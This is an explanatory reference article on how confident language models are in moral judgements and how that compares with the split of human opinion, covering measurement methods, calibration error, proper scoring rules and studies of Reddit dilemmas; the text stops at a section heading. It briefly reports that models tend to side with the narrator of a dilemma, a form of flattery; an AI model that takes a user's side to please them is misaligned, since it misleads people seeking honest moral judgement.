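# Confidence in AI moral judgements and agreement with the spread of human moral opinion

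## What confidence and agreement mean for a moral answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. Many people bring moral questions to chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model may favour its answer only slightly or with near certainty. Researchers compare how strongly it favours that answer with how much people agree on the same question, which can range from an even split to unanimity. They ask whether a model that favoured its answers less strongly would better match the opinions of a public that disagrees.

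*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses moral dilemmas collected from Reddit. In one example, someone refuses to pay for a brother's graduate school. The numbers that follow are invented. Of 100 people, 70 find the refusal acceptable and 30 find it unacceptable. Three models judge the same case. The first puts a probability of 0.99 on "acceptable", the second 0.70 and the third 0.50.

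Which model is right depends on what the probability is supposed to represent. If it should identify the majority's answer, the first two models succeed and the third favours neither answer. If it should equal the share of people who give the answer, the second model is exact. The third is off by 0.20, which is closer than the first, off by 0.29, although a program that returned 0.50 for every question would do as well as the third here. If the probability should express how sure one should be that the refusal is permissible, the vote does not settle which model is right, because majorities can be wrong.

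Real models differ in confidence nearly as much as the imagined ones. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) had eight models rate moral cases on a seven-point scale and recorded the probability each gave to its own most likely rating. DeepSeek-V3.2 was lowest, at about 0.69, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.98. DeepSeek also chose the ends of the scale most often, so a model that gives more extreme ratings isn't necessarily more confident in them.

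### Three readings of confidence

Researchers estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, its repeated answers or the confidence it states. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the methods in the same way.

A token is a word or a fragment of one. To get a token probability, the researcher labels the options A and B, ends the prompt with a phrase such as "Final answer:" and looks up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters as the next token. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes the usual next step, a softmax over the labels. With log-probabilities a and b, the probability of option A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). If the model gives 0.60 to A, 0.20 to B and 0.20 to all other tokens, the softmax gives 0.75 for A and discards the last 0.20, which may include the first tokens of a refusal or of "it depends". The discarded share can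 be large. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) measured how much probability fell on the answer options and found an average of at least 30 per cent, which it treated as sufficient.

The second method is to ask a model the same question many times and count its answers. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) did this with 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas, partly because token probabilities are unavailable for several commercial models. It worded each dilemma in three question styles, put the two actions in both orders, and drew ten answers for each of the six versions. Matching rules then assigned every written answer to one of the actions. The share of answers that favour an action, averaged over the versions, is its "marginal action likelihood". *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026)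 also took 60 samples per dilemma, using 22 newer models.

Stated confidence is the simplest kind to obtain because researchers can prompt the model for it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, prompted for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. The meaning of "correct" is clear for a factual question, but on a moral question the model might be rating the truth of a moral claim, the soundness of its argument or the chance that a reader will agree, and readers can't tell which from the number.

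The readings can differ for mundane reasons, such as temperature, a setting that divides the log-probabilities before the model draws a token. At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged, at 0 the model always takes the most likely token, and above 1 the differences between probabilities shrink. If a model replies with a single letter and gives the letter for "acceptable" a probability of 0.70, it chooses that letter in about 70 of 100 runs at temperature 1 and in all 100 at temperature 0. Confidence measured by counting answers therefore rises from 0.70 to 1.00, although the model is the same.

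A model's answer can also depend on the order of the actions and the wording of the question. A model that always picks whichever action comes first would score 0.50 across both orders, the same as a model with no preference in either order, even though it is certain in each prompt. Scherrer and colleagues therefore measured consistency across question forms separately from uncertainty within a form, and they found models of both kinds.

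A model that answers one prompt consistently can still change its verdict when the question is asked differently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 Reddit dilemmas. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never varied across repeats of the same prompt, though at a temperature of 0.4, which makes a model's most likely answer come up more often. Across the four models, small edits to the story flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about what chance variation between runs would produce, while a change in the narrator's point of view flipped 24.3 per cent. When only the instructions changed, for instance to ask for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts agreed just 67.6 per cent of the time. Confidence measured by repeating a prompt therefore applies only to that way of asking the question, unless the study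 also varies how it is asked.

Researchers must also decide how to count refusals. In an older test on opinion questions, *My Answer is C* (2024) recorded a refusal rate of 51.4 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and much lower rates for the largest. Scherrer and colleagues left refusals out of the count and entered 0.5 where a model gave no valid answer in any run of a question form. This convention is reasonable, but it makes a model that declines to judge look the same as one that weighs both sides equally.

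A literature review summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence is less reliable than its token probabilities and more prone to overstatement. Kim and Kang give reason for caution about ranking the two methods. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, and the change reversed which method looked better calibrated in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset. Their questions were factual, but the mechanism is not specific to factual questions. The only study of moral questions so far is *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a small exploratory study of one small model. In one of its two sets of dilemma variants, every confidence rating the model stated was 8 or 9 out of 10, although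 across its 31 responses the model did not reach the same verdict in every variant.

All three readings also depend on post-training, in which developers take a base model, which has finished its initial learning from text, and train it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that instruction training harms calibration on questions with known answers, and that the chat format harms it further. Models were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answer than in the identical answer from a user. Post-training can also make moral answers more decisive.

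### What the number stands for

Even once the method is settled, a figure of 0.70 can mean different things. It could be a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.70 that the refusal is acceptable, and so 0.30 that it is wrong. It could be a prediction that 70 per cent of people find the refusal acceptable. It could describe the hesitation of one person, who leans towards "acceptable" but would say otherwise on some days. Or it could describe disagreement among 100 people, with 70 firmly on one side and 30 firmly on the other.

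A model's credence in a moral answer can differ from the share of people it predicts will agree. A committed vegetarian may be certain that eating meat is wrong and know that most of her neighbours think it fine. Similarly, a model could put 0.99 on "acceptable" when asked for its own judgement of the brother's case, and answer "about 70" when asked how many people in 100 would agree. The two answers do not conflict, and the second matches the actual share. A researcher who reads the 0.99 as a forecast of opinion will record an error of 0.29, even though the model forecast correctly when asked to. In its constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic refers to both matters when it asks for good judgement "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement".

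Experiments show that models can describe a distribution more accurately than their answer probabilities reflect it. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the exact bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The models came much closer when they wrote out the percentages or produced a string of 30 flips.

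*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) finds something similar with survey questions. It compared the token probabilities of three open models with the percentages the same models wrote down for questions from the World Values Survey, using data from 66 countries and regions. The two methods gave the same most likely answer on only 56 to 68 per cent of questions. The written percentages were a little more evenly spread than people's real answers, while the token probabilities were far more concentrated. In part of this test, the prompt asked the model to respond as a typical member of a national group, so those token probabilities reflect the role and cannot count as the model's own view. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds the same pattern in behavioural-science tasks, where most general-purpose models describe a distribution of human responses more accurately than they reproduce it when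 sampled. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tend to do the reverse.

Hesitation and disagreement are harder to tell apart, because doing so requires asking the same people more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated certain pairs over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. One pair comes close to the invented 70/30 case. Patient A would gain five years of life and had waited seven years, while patient B would gain ten, had waited three and had two elderly dependents. The answers split 71.9 to 28.1, and on average participants made their own usual choice 87.9 per cent of the time. That figure would have been about 72 per cent if everyone had been equally torn and 100 per cent if everyone had been firm, so the split reflected both hesitation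 and disagreement. In a larger study with the same kind of task, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found that 404 people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often on the harder cases.

Work on models mostly uses disagreement among people as a substitute for individual uncertainty. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, explain that they compare a model's uncertainty with the division of opinion in a group because individual uncertainty is difficult to measure reliably. Russo and colleagues query a model once for each human vote, which treats one model as if it were a crowd. This is a fair test of whether the model can stand in for a crowd, but it shows little about whether the model is uncertain where a thoughtful individual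 would be.

### The human split, and whose split it is

The human split is the share of people who give each answer to a moral question, here 70 per cent "acceptable" and 30 per cent "unacceptable". The consensus level is the share who give the majority answer, here 0.70. On a two-way question it ranges from 0.5, an even split, to 1.0, when everyone agrees. Russo and colleagues computed both for 1,618 dilemmas using 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

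Overconfidence usually means that a forecaster is right less often than its confidence implies. Moral questions rarely have a known correct answer, so here the word means favouring an answer more strongly than the split in human opinion does. By this definition, the model at 0.99 is overconfident and the one at 0.50 is underconfident. These labels describe each model's distance from human opinion, not the quality of its ethics. Distributional alignment is how closely a model's distribution of answers matches that of a stated population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes it as a match between the output distribution and a reference distribution. With two options, it can be measured by the difference between the model's share and the population's share for either option.

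The reference distribution comes from a particular group of people, the reference population, and every result depends on which group is used. For Russo and colleagues, it is the people who comment on a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, excluding the few who gave a verdict other than plain right or wrong. Suppose that in a place where siblings are expected to support one another, only 40 per cent would accept the brother's treatment. The model at 0.70 would then be off by 0.30, and the model at 0.50 would be the closest of the three.

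A model can closely match a population's answers without having learned much about that population. Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 countries and regions by how well the percentages written by one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, fitted each one's answers. Mongolia came second, although the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. They attribute this to the Mongolian answers being spread almost evenly across the options. A model that spreads its percentages widely will fit such a country regardless of what it has learned about it.

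### Two expectations about lower confidence

If models are overconfident in this sense, an obvious remedy is to lower their confidence. This might bring their answers closer to the spread of human opinion, because the model already favours the majority's answer and only gives it too much probability. Lowering that probability would leave more for the minority's answer. Alternatively, it might only add noise. The model would then give the minority's answer more often, but at random, and would be no better at identifying which questions divide people or why.

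Meister and colleagues report results that support each side. They measured the distance between models' answers and those of demographic groups on opinion questions and book preferences. Lower scores are better, and treating all options as equally likely scores 0.363. Adjusting the temperature improved the score for GPT-4's token probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, but improved Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469. The Llama result is weaker evidence for the pessimists than it seems, because a high enough temperature makes any model treat all options as equally likely, which would bring its score to 0.363. The chosen temperature was evidently not the best one for this measure.

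Two dilemmas show how both expectations can hold at once. Suppose people split 70/30 on the first and 95/5 on the second, and a model gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99 on each. Its errors, measured as the gaps between its probabilities and the human shares, are 0.29 and 0.04. A temperature of about 5.4 lowers both probabilities to 0.70, which changes the errors to 0 and 0.25. The average error falls from 0.165 to 0.125, so the model is closer to people overall, but it now greatly understates their agreement on the second dilemma. Because the model started with the same probability for both majority answers, any single temperature would keep them equal and could not separate the disputed question from the near-consensus.

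## How to measure calibration when people disagree

The higher temperature in the two-dilemma example could count as progress under one measure of error but not under another. The most common measure comes from forecasting, where each event has one outcome, and it can give misleading results when people disagree about the answer.

### Expected calibration error

A weather forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them. Similarly, the answers a model gives with a confidence of 0.70 should be correct about 70 per cent of the time.

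The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. For each question, the researcher notes which answer the model favours and the probability it gives to that answer. The questions then go into bins by that probability, for instance one bin for 0.5 to 0.6 and another for 0.6 to 0.7. In each bin, the researcher works out the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of the model's answers that are correct. The final figure averages the gaps between the two, and larger bins count for more:

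ECE = sum over bins of (questions in bin / all questions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 85 right, then gives another 100 with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 60 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.10 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, so the ECE is 0.075.

The calibration formula needs a correct answer to every question. When people disagree, researchers commonly treat the majority's answer as correct. The result then measures calibration to the majority, which is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it gives the majority answer.

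Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that the expected calibration error (ECE) is misleading when the majority's answer is treated as the correct one. In their view, a model should count as perfectly calibrated if the probability it gives each answer equals the share of people who choose that answer. Such a model always favours the majority's answer, so its accuracy is 1. But its confidence equals the majority's share, which is below 1 wherever anyone dissents. Its ECE is therefore above zero, and grows with the amount of disagreement, even though the model is perfectly calibrated by their standard.

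If 100 dilemmas each split people 70/30, a model that always reports 0.70 confidence in the majority's answer has an accuracy of 1.00 against the majority label. Its calibration error is therefore 0.30 against that label, but 0 against the split. A model that always reports 1.00 has an error of 0 against the majority label and 0.30 against the split.

The same thing happens with real votes. Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a dataset for natural-language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It has 100 votes on each sentence pair, and its creators chose pairs that had divided an earlier panel of five. These are not moral questions, but few moral datasets have as many votes per question. When Baan and colleagues entered the human vote shares as if they were a model's predictions, the ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, an older and much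 smaller language model, scored 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the people it was supposed to match.

Calibration to the majority is still useful for learning how often a model's verdict will match the majority's, and for that purpose the model at 1.00 is the right one. Problems arise when a researcher takes a low ECE as evidence that a model reflects the spread of opinion, or adjusts the model to lower its ECE.

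Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that such an adjustment can make calibration worse when labels are split. They generated artificial data in three clusters. Every point in two of the clusters had one certain label, while labels in the third split 70/30. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels alone, then applied temperature scaling, which chooses one temperature for all questions so that the model's probabilities fit a set of labels. Fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the network more confident. This reduced the ECE against the majority labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but raised the ECE against labels drawn at random in proportion to the split from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent.

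Their second ECE uses the same formula but compares the model's confidence with the share of people who chose the same answer. In the example of the 100 dilemmas, it would give the model that reports 0.70 an error near 0, as it should. But it still averages within bins, so it can miss errors on individual dilemmas. If half the dilemmas split people 90/10 and half 50/50, a model that reports 0.70 on all of them matches the average share and gets an error of 0, although it is off by 0.20 on every dilemma.

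### Comparing the model with each split

To avoid this averaging, Baan and colleagues compare the model with people one question at a time. They call a model calibrated on a question if the probability it assigns to each answer equals the share of people who chose that answer. This is calibration to the human split, and they propose three ways to measure how far a model is from it.

Their entropy error is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the human split. For two answers with shares s and 1 − s, entropy in bits is −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s), which gives 0.88 for a 70/30 split. A negative error means that the model's probabilities are more concentrated than the human split. The measure doesn't depend on which answer gets the larger share, so a model that gives 0.70 to the minority's answer in a 70/30 split has an entropy error of zero.

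The ranking score is the share of questions on which the model ranks the answers in the same order as people. It ignores the size of the probabilities. With only two answers, it is how often the model's top answer matches the majority's.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability and the human share for each answer. With two answers, it equals the gap between the model's probability and the human share for either answer, which is the error used for the brother's case. It is the strictest of the three measures because it is 0 only when every probability matches the human share.

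How much temperature scaling appears to help depends heavily on the measure. Baan and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa on roughly 1,500 ChaosNLI pairs. They chose the temperature, 2.0, that gave the lowest ECE on those same pairs, so the test was as favourable to the method as possible. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the mean total variation distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Accuracy stayed at 0.74 and the ranking score at 0.62, because a temperature cannot change the order of a model's answers. The average entropy error rose from −0.26 to +0.12, so the model's answers went from less spread out than people's, on average, to more spread out.

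The individual distances show that, after scaling, RoBERTa was badly wrong on fewer pairs but also matched people closely on fewer. Scaling had compressed its probabilities into a narrower range, which helped where the model had been far too confident and hurt where near certainty had been right.

For comparison, Baan and colleagues also drew 20 of the 100 votes on each pair and treated them as a forecast of the full split. These small human panels made far smaller errors than RoBERTa did, with or without scaling. The panels have a slight advantage because their votes are among the 100, but that advantage is too small to explain the difference.

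A temperature fitted to the human split would have helped more. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the human splits, for nine combinations of model and dataset. The temperature fitted to the splits was higher in all nine. For the language model BERT-base on part of ChaosNLI, the squared error against the split was 0.206 with the temperature fitted to majority labels and 0.156 with the one fitted to the splits. So the gain that Baan and colleagues found was small partly because they fitted the temperature to majority labels, and only partly because of the method itself. But even the better temperature is a single number for every question, so it has the same weakness that the two dilemmas showed.

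### Proper scoring rules

Baan and colleagues also state that total variation distance is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule gives a forecast a score after the outcome is known. It is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report gives an equally good one. Researchers use these scores to train and select models, so an improper score favours models that misreport.

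Their statement holds if the researcher knows the true split, since only an exact match gives a distance of 0. It fails in the usual sense of the term, where the outcomes are individual votes. Suppose 70 per cent of a population would accept an action and the researcher has one vote per question. A model that reports p is off by 1 − p when the vote is "acceptable" and by p when it is not. Its average error is 0.70(1 − p) + 0.30p, or 0.70 − 0.40p. Reporting the true share of 0.70 gives an error of 0.42, while reporting 1.00 gives a lower error of 0.30. A model selected on this score would therefore become overconfident.

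More votes weaken the effect. The report with the lowest expected distance is the median of the shares that a panel might show, which is 0.80 for panels of five and 0.70 for panels of 100. The distances on ChaosNLI are therefore sound, but those from a dataset with three or five votes per question slightly favour decisive models.

The table gives the average score on single votes when the true share is 0.70. Lower scores are better, and the last column shows which report scores best. Cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence use natural logarithms.

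| Measure | Report 0.50 | Report 0.70 | Report 0.99 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.304 | 1.00 |
| Squared error | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.294 | 0.70 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.611 | 1.389 | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.216 | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.82 |

Squared error, also known as the Brier score, is strictly proper. If the model gives probability p and the true share is s, the average score on single votes is (p − s)² + s(1 − s). The model affects only the first term, which is 0 when p equals s. Many studies add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the score, so scores from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

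Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer each person chose. Tao and colleagues show that it too is strictly proper. Subtracting the entropy of the human split gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) interprets this divergence as the extra surprise from using the model in place of the human distribution. Neither measure has an upper limit. A model that reports 1.00 has an infinite cross-entropy if even one person disagrees, and a few extreme answers can dominate an average. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by adding a small constant such as 0.01 to each probability and rescaling, which is sensible but makes the result depend on the constant.

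Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, so it never exceeds ln 2. Its square root, which Moore and colleagues use, is a distance in the strict mathematical sense. As the table shows, the divergence itself isn't proper on single votes, though it encourages overconfidence less than absolute distance does. It is a reasonable choice when the split is well estimated, and an extreme answer distorts the average less than it does with cross-entropy.

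The Dirichlet-multinomial loss, which researchers have used to fine-tune models on the moral anecdotes in the Scruples collection, scores all the votes on a question together. The model produces two positive numbers, a and b, in place of one probability. Its predicted share is a/(a + b), and a larger sum a + b means more confidence in that share. With a = 7 and b = 3, the predicted share is 70 per cent and the standard deviation of the vote count is about 5 votes out of 32. With a = 70 and b = 30, the predicted share is the same but the standard deviation is about 3 votes. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a and b give to the actual count.

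This loss distinguishes a belief that people are divided from a lack of knowledge about how they divide, which a single probability cannot do. It needs several votes per question, because with one vote it reduces to ordinary cross-entropy on a/(a + b). The size of the loss also depends on the number of votes. With 32 votes, a model that assigns equal probability to every count from 0 to 32 has a loss of ln 33, or 3.50, which is not comparable with a cross-entropy per vote.

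Strictly proper scores are useful on a small budget because they can work with one label per question. Tao and colleagues used cross-entropy to fit a temperature on a collection of photographs with about 51 labels each. They fitted it once to the full split of labels for each image and once to a single label drawn at random from that split. The remaining ECE against the full split was 1.51 per cent with all the labels and 1.53 per cent with one. Single labels are noisy, but under a strictly proper score the noise averages out over thousands of questions. Majority labels leave out the minority on every question, and adding more questions doesn't correct that error.

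Even so, *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) observed that most papers proposing new methods for learning from disagreement still tested them against a single correct label.

### When lower confidence improves the score

The following derivation, which is original to this reference, uses ordinary least squares to find when making a model less decisive brings its judgements closer to people's.

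The same one of the two answers, say "acceptable", is used for every question. The model's probability for that answer minus ½ is m, and the share of people who chose it minus ½ is h. Both run from −½ to ½, and 0 means an even split. In the brother's case, the model's probability is 0.99, so m = 0.49, and the human share is 0.70, so h = 0.20.

Now multiply every m by the same number k. With k = 1 nothing changes, and with k = 0 the model reports 0.50 on everything. Values in between mix the model's answer with a coin toss. The average squared error over all questions is

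mean (km − h)² = k² mean(m²) − 2k mean(mh) + mean(h²)

This is a parabola in k, and its lowest point is at

k = mean(mh) / mean(m²)

Lowering a model's confidence by some amount improves the score whenever this value is below 1, that is, whenever mean(mh) is less than mean(m²). Models can meet this condition for very different reasons.

A model may favour the right answers too strongly. Suppose it reports 0.99 on both of the dilemmas that split people 70/30 and 95/5. Then m is 0.49 for both, while h is 0.20 for the first and 0.45 for the second. The best k is 0.66, which moves both reports to 0.825 and lowers the mean squared error from 0.043 to 0.016. The average absolute distance falls to 0.125, the same as when the temperature moved both reports to 0.70. Any common report between 0.70 and 0.95 gives that distance, which is another reason the average absolute distance is not very informative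 here.

The model's answers may also be unrelated to human opinion. Suppose 70 per cent of people answer "acceptable" on two dilemmas and 30 per cent do on two others. Within each pair, a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.99 on one dilemma and 0.01 on the other. The products mh cancel out, so mean(mh) is 0 and the best k is 0. The squared error falls from 0.280 at full confidence to 0.100 at k = ½ and 0.040 at k = 0. This is an 86 per cent improvement, even though the model picks the majority's answer only half the time and contains no information about where people disagree.

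Cross-entropy behaves in the same way. As k rises from 0, its average initially changes at a rate of −4 mean(mh). The curve bends upwards throughout, so if mean(mh) is 0, the lowest point is again at k = 0. A better score after lowering a model's confidence therefore does not by itself show that the model learned anything about people. This applies whether a study raises the temperature or uses attention dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model's attention as it answers.

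A best k above 0 is only a little more informative. If most people find most of the actions in a dataset acceptable, a model that answers "acceptable" to everything will have a positive mean(mh) without distinguishing one dilemma from another. Even when a model gives the answer most people prefer, as in the two dilemmas, its confidence may not reflect how strongly they prefer it. Lowering confidence by a common factor adds no information about which answer people prefer or how strongly they prefer it.

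A common factor also cannot correct a model that leans too far towards one answer, for instance by condemning too much. Maia Polo and colleagues, who adjust the scores that language models give to chatbot replies, fit both a scale and a shift to the log-odds. The scale works like a temperature, and the shift moves all the answers in one direction. This adjustment removes a general lean, but by itself it cannot distinguish disputed questions from settled ones.

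*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested the difference between softer and better-informed answers. Kohli fine-tuned a small language model on ChaosNLI in three ways. One version learned from majority labels, another from the full splits of 100 votes, and a third with label smoothing, which takes a fixed amount of probability from the majority label and spreads it equally over all the answers. Because the amount is the same for every pair, the third version's results show the effect of softness alone.

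Smoothing brought the model's answers closer to people's, reducing the Kullback-Leibler divergence from 0.226 with majority labels to 0.175 at best, compared with 0.136 with the full splits. With the heaviest smoothing, the divergence fell from 0.299 to 0.143 on the most disputed third of the pairs but rose from 0.158 to 0.265 on the clearest third. Kohli also computed the entropy correlation, which compares the entropy of the model's answers with the entropy of the human votes across questions and is high when the model is less certain where people are more divided. Smoothing did not meaningfully raise this correlation, which was 0.487 with majority labels, between 0.446 and 0.489 at the five strengths of smoothing, and 0.643 with the full splits.

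The squared error can be divided the same way. For each possible answer, Kohli grouped the pairs by the model's probability and computed reliability and resolution. Reliability is the gap between the average prediction and the average human share within the groups (lower is better). Resolution is how much the human shares differ from group to group (higher is better). Smoothing cut reliability from 0.033 to 0.012 and left resolution almost unchanged, at 0.161 against 0.160. The full splits brought reliability to 0.005 and resolution to 0.171. If a paper reports both terms, readers can in principle tell how much of its gain came from softer answers alone.

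Work on cyberbullying, which is closer to moral judgement, has similar results. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments, each rated for severity by five people. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered a classifier's squared error against the split in people's ratings from 0.294 to 0.182, while retraining on the splits, together with a finer adjustment, lowered it to 0.137. But the models' uncertainty was barely better than guessing at identifying the comments that divided people, with a detection score of 0.54 compared with 0.50 for guessing. Adjusting the probabilities to fit the splits left that score at chance level.

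Fitting a temperature to majority labels made this classifier better but made the artificial network of Tao and colleagues worse, because the two models started with different levels of confidence. The classifier was overconfident even as a predictor of the majority label, so the fitted temperature softened its answers. The network was underconfident by that standard, so the temperature sharpened its answers. Neither result can be generalised to another model unless we know how confident that model was before the correction.

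### The 50/50 baseline and the sampling floor

A score means little unless the reader knows what an uninformed answerer and a perfect one would get. Both scores are easy to calculate for two-way questions, and readers will need at least one of them to interpret many of the studies in later sections.

The uninformed answerer gives both options a probability of one half on every question, so its cross-entropy is always ln 2, or 0.693. Its total variation distance is the consensus level minus 0.5, and its squared error for one answer is the square of that distance, h². A model with a cross-entropy above 0.693 does worse than the uninformed answerer, which can easily happen if the model is confident. For example, a model that always reports 0.99 for its favoured answer does better than the uninformed answerer only if more than 85 per cent of the votes agree with it, so it does worse on every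 70/30 dilemma even when it sides with the majority.

The coin is also hard to beat by much. On a 70/30 question the best possible cross-entropy is the entropy of the split, 0.611, which is 0.082 better than the coin's. At 60/40 the gap is 0.020. On strongly disputed dilemmas, even a good model can therefore beat the coin only slightly, and a model that has merely moved towards 0.50 will look nearly perfect. Dogah similarly warns that low confidence can resemble agreement with the split by accident when accuracy is low, as with three models that matched the majority on just 50 to 53 per cent of one set of three-way questions.

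The sampling floor comes from the limited number of votes. If the true share is s and n people vote, the observed share will differ from s by chance, and the average squared difference is

s(1 − s) / n

With 32 votes, the average in the Reddit data of Russo and colleagues, and a true share of 0.70, the sampling variance of the observed share is 0.21/32, or about 0.0066. Its square root is 0.081, and the average absolute difference between the observed and true shares is about 0.065. A model that correctly reported 0.70 on every such dilemma would therefore still differ from the data by about 0.065 on average. Bisharat and colleagues had only five ratings per comment, so their data are much noisier. They estimated by simulation that even a perfect classifier would have a three-way squared error of 0.069, so the retrained classifier's 0.137 is closer to perfect than it looks.

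For squared error on one answer, a researcher can remove the noise by subtracting x(1 − x)/(n − 1) for each question, where x is the observed share and n is the number of votes. Total variation distance has no correction that simple. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has a floor of roughly 1/(2n) on a two-way question, or 0.016 with 32 votes. The noise does not inflate cross-entropy, because cross-entropy averages over individual votes, but even a perfect model cannot score below the entropy of the split.

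Sampling noise is greatest where people are most divided. With 32 votes, it alone produces an expected squared error of 0.0078 for an even split and 0.0015 for a 95/5 split. Some of the extra squared error that models show on disputed questions would therefore remain even if they predicted the true split exactly. Small panels also make people look more united than they are. An evenly divided population will produce an average majority of 57 per cent among 32 voters, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance.

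Comparing people with other people accounts for the noise without any formula. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation distance of 0.49 between the labels from a group of language models and those from human annotators. This is only slightly more than the 0.45 between two groups of the annotators, and well below the 0.75 between randomised model labels and the human ones. Without these baselines, 0.49 would look like poor agreement.

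Measures that track disagreement need the most votes. Kohli drew smaller panels from the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI pair and trained models on them. Ten votes per pair gave 91 per cent of the possible improvement in Kullback-Leibler divergence but only 74 per cent of the improvement in entropy correlation, which needed 20 to 50 votes to reach a similar share. Small panels also limit what a test can measure. The entropy of ten votes correlated with the entropy of all 100 at only 0.74, and that of three votes at 0.44. A model that reproduced the 100-vote splits exactly would therefore reach an entropy correlation of no more than about 0.74 on a test with ten votes per question.

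## How far models' moral answers differ from the human split

Two studies compare a model's repeated answers with many people's votes, one on personal conflicts from Reddit and the other on choices between kidney patients. In both, models varied their answers much less than people did, though the gap on Reddit looks different when compared with the score a coin flip would get.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

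Russo and colleagues built their dataset from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each one without the forum's framing, partly because models tend to side with the narrator. On the original posts, the divergence between models and people was 0.12 where more than 90 per cent of commenters supported the narrator, but above 0.35 where more than 90 per cent condemned them. After rewriting, it was 0.12 and 0.14 respectively.

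Ten models judged the rewritten dilemmas: GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, three Claude models from the 3 and 3.5 generations, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, Qwen 1.5 72B and DBRX. All date from 2024 or early 2025. Each model was prompted to act as an impartial moral evaluator, call the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable, and give a reason. It answered once for every human vote, at temperature 1. The gap is the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's.

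The mean gap between the models' answers and the human split was 0.25 for the OpenAI models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and larger for the rest. However, the appendix lists gaps of 0.23 to 0.25 for the individual OpenAI models and 0.29 to 0.33 for the individual Claude models, so the Claude mean is probably higher than 0.28.

Russo and colleagues also tried two ways of making the answers more varied. The first gave the model a different persona for each vote, in case the gap arose because a model answers as only one sort of person. One version drew each persona's age and gender from those users had stated for themselves. The other inferred age, gender and political leaning from the forums where each commenter had posted. The gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, no smaller than those for the OpenAI models without personas. This could mean that demographic differences don't explain much of the disagreement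 on the forum, or that models are poor at playing the people described.

The second way, a panel that pooled answers from all ten models, had the smallest gap, 0.22. The members' own gaps averaged 0.29, so pooling removed about a quarter of the error. Pooling always gives a smaller error than the members' average unless all the models err in the same direction. For example, if one model is 0.3 too high on a dilemma and another is 0.3 too low, their average is exact. The best single model, o1, had a gap of 0.23, only 0.01 larger than the panel's.

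### Comparison with a coin

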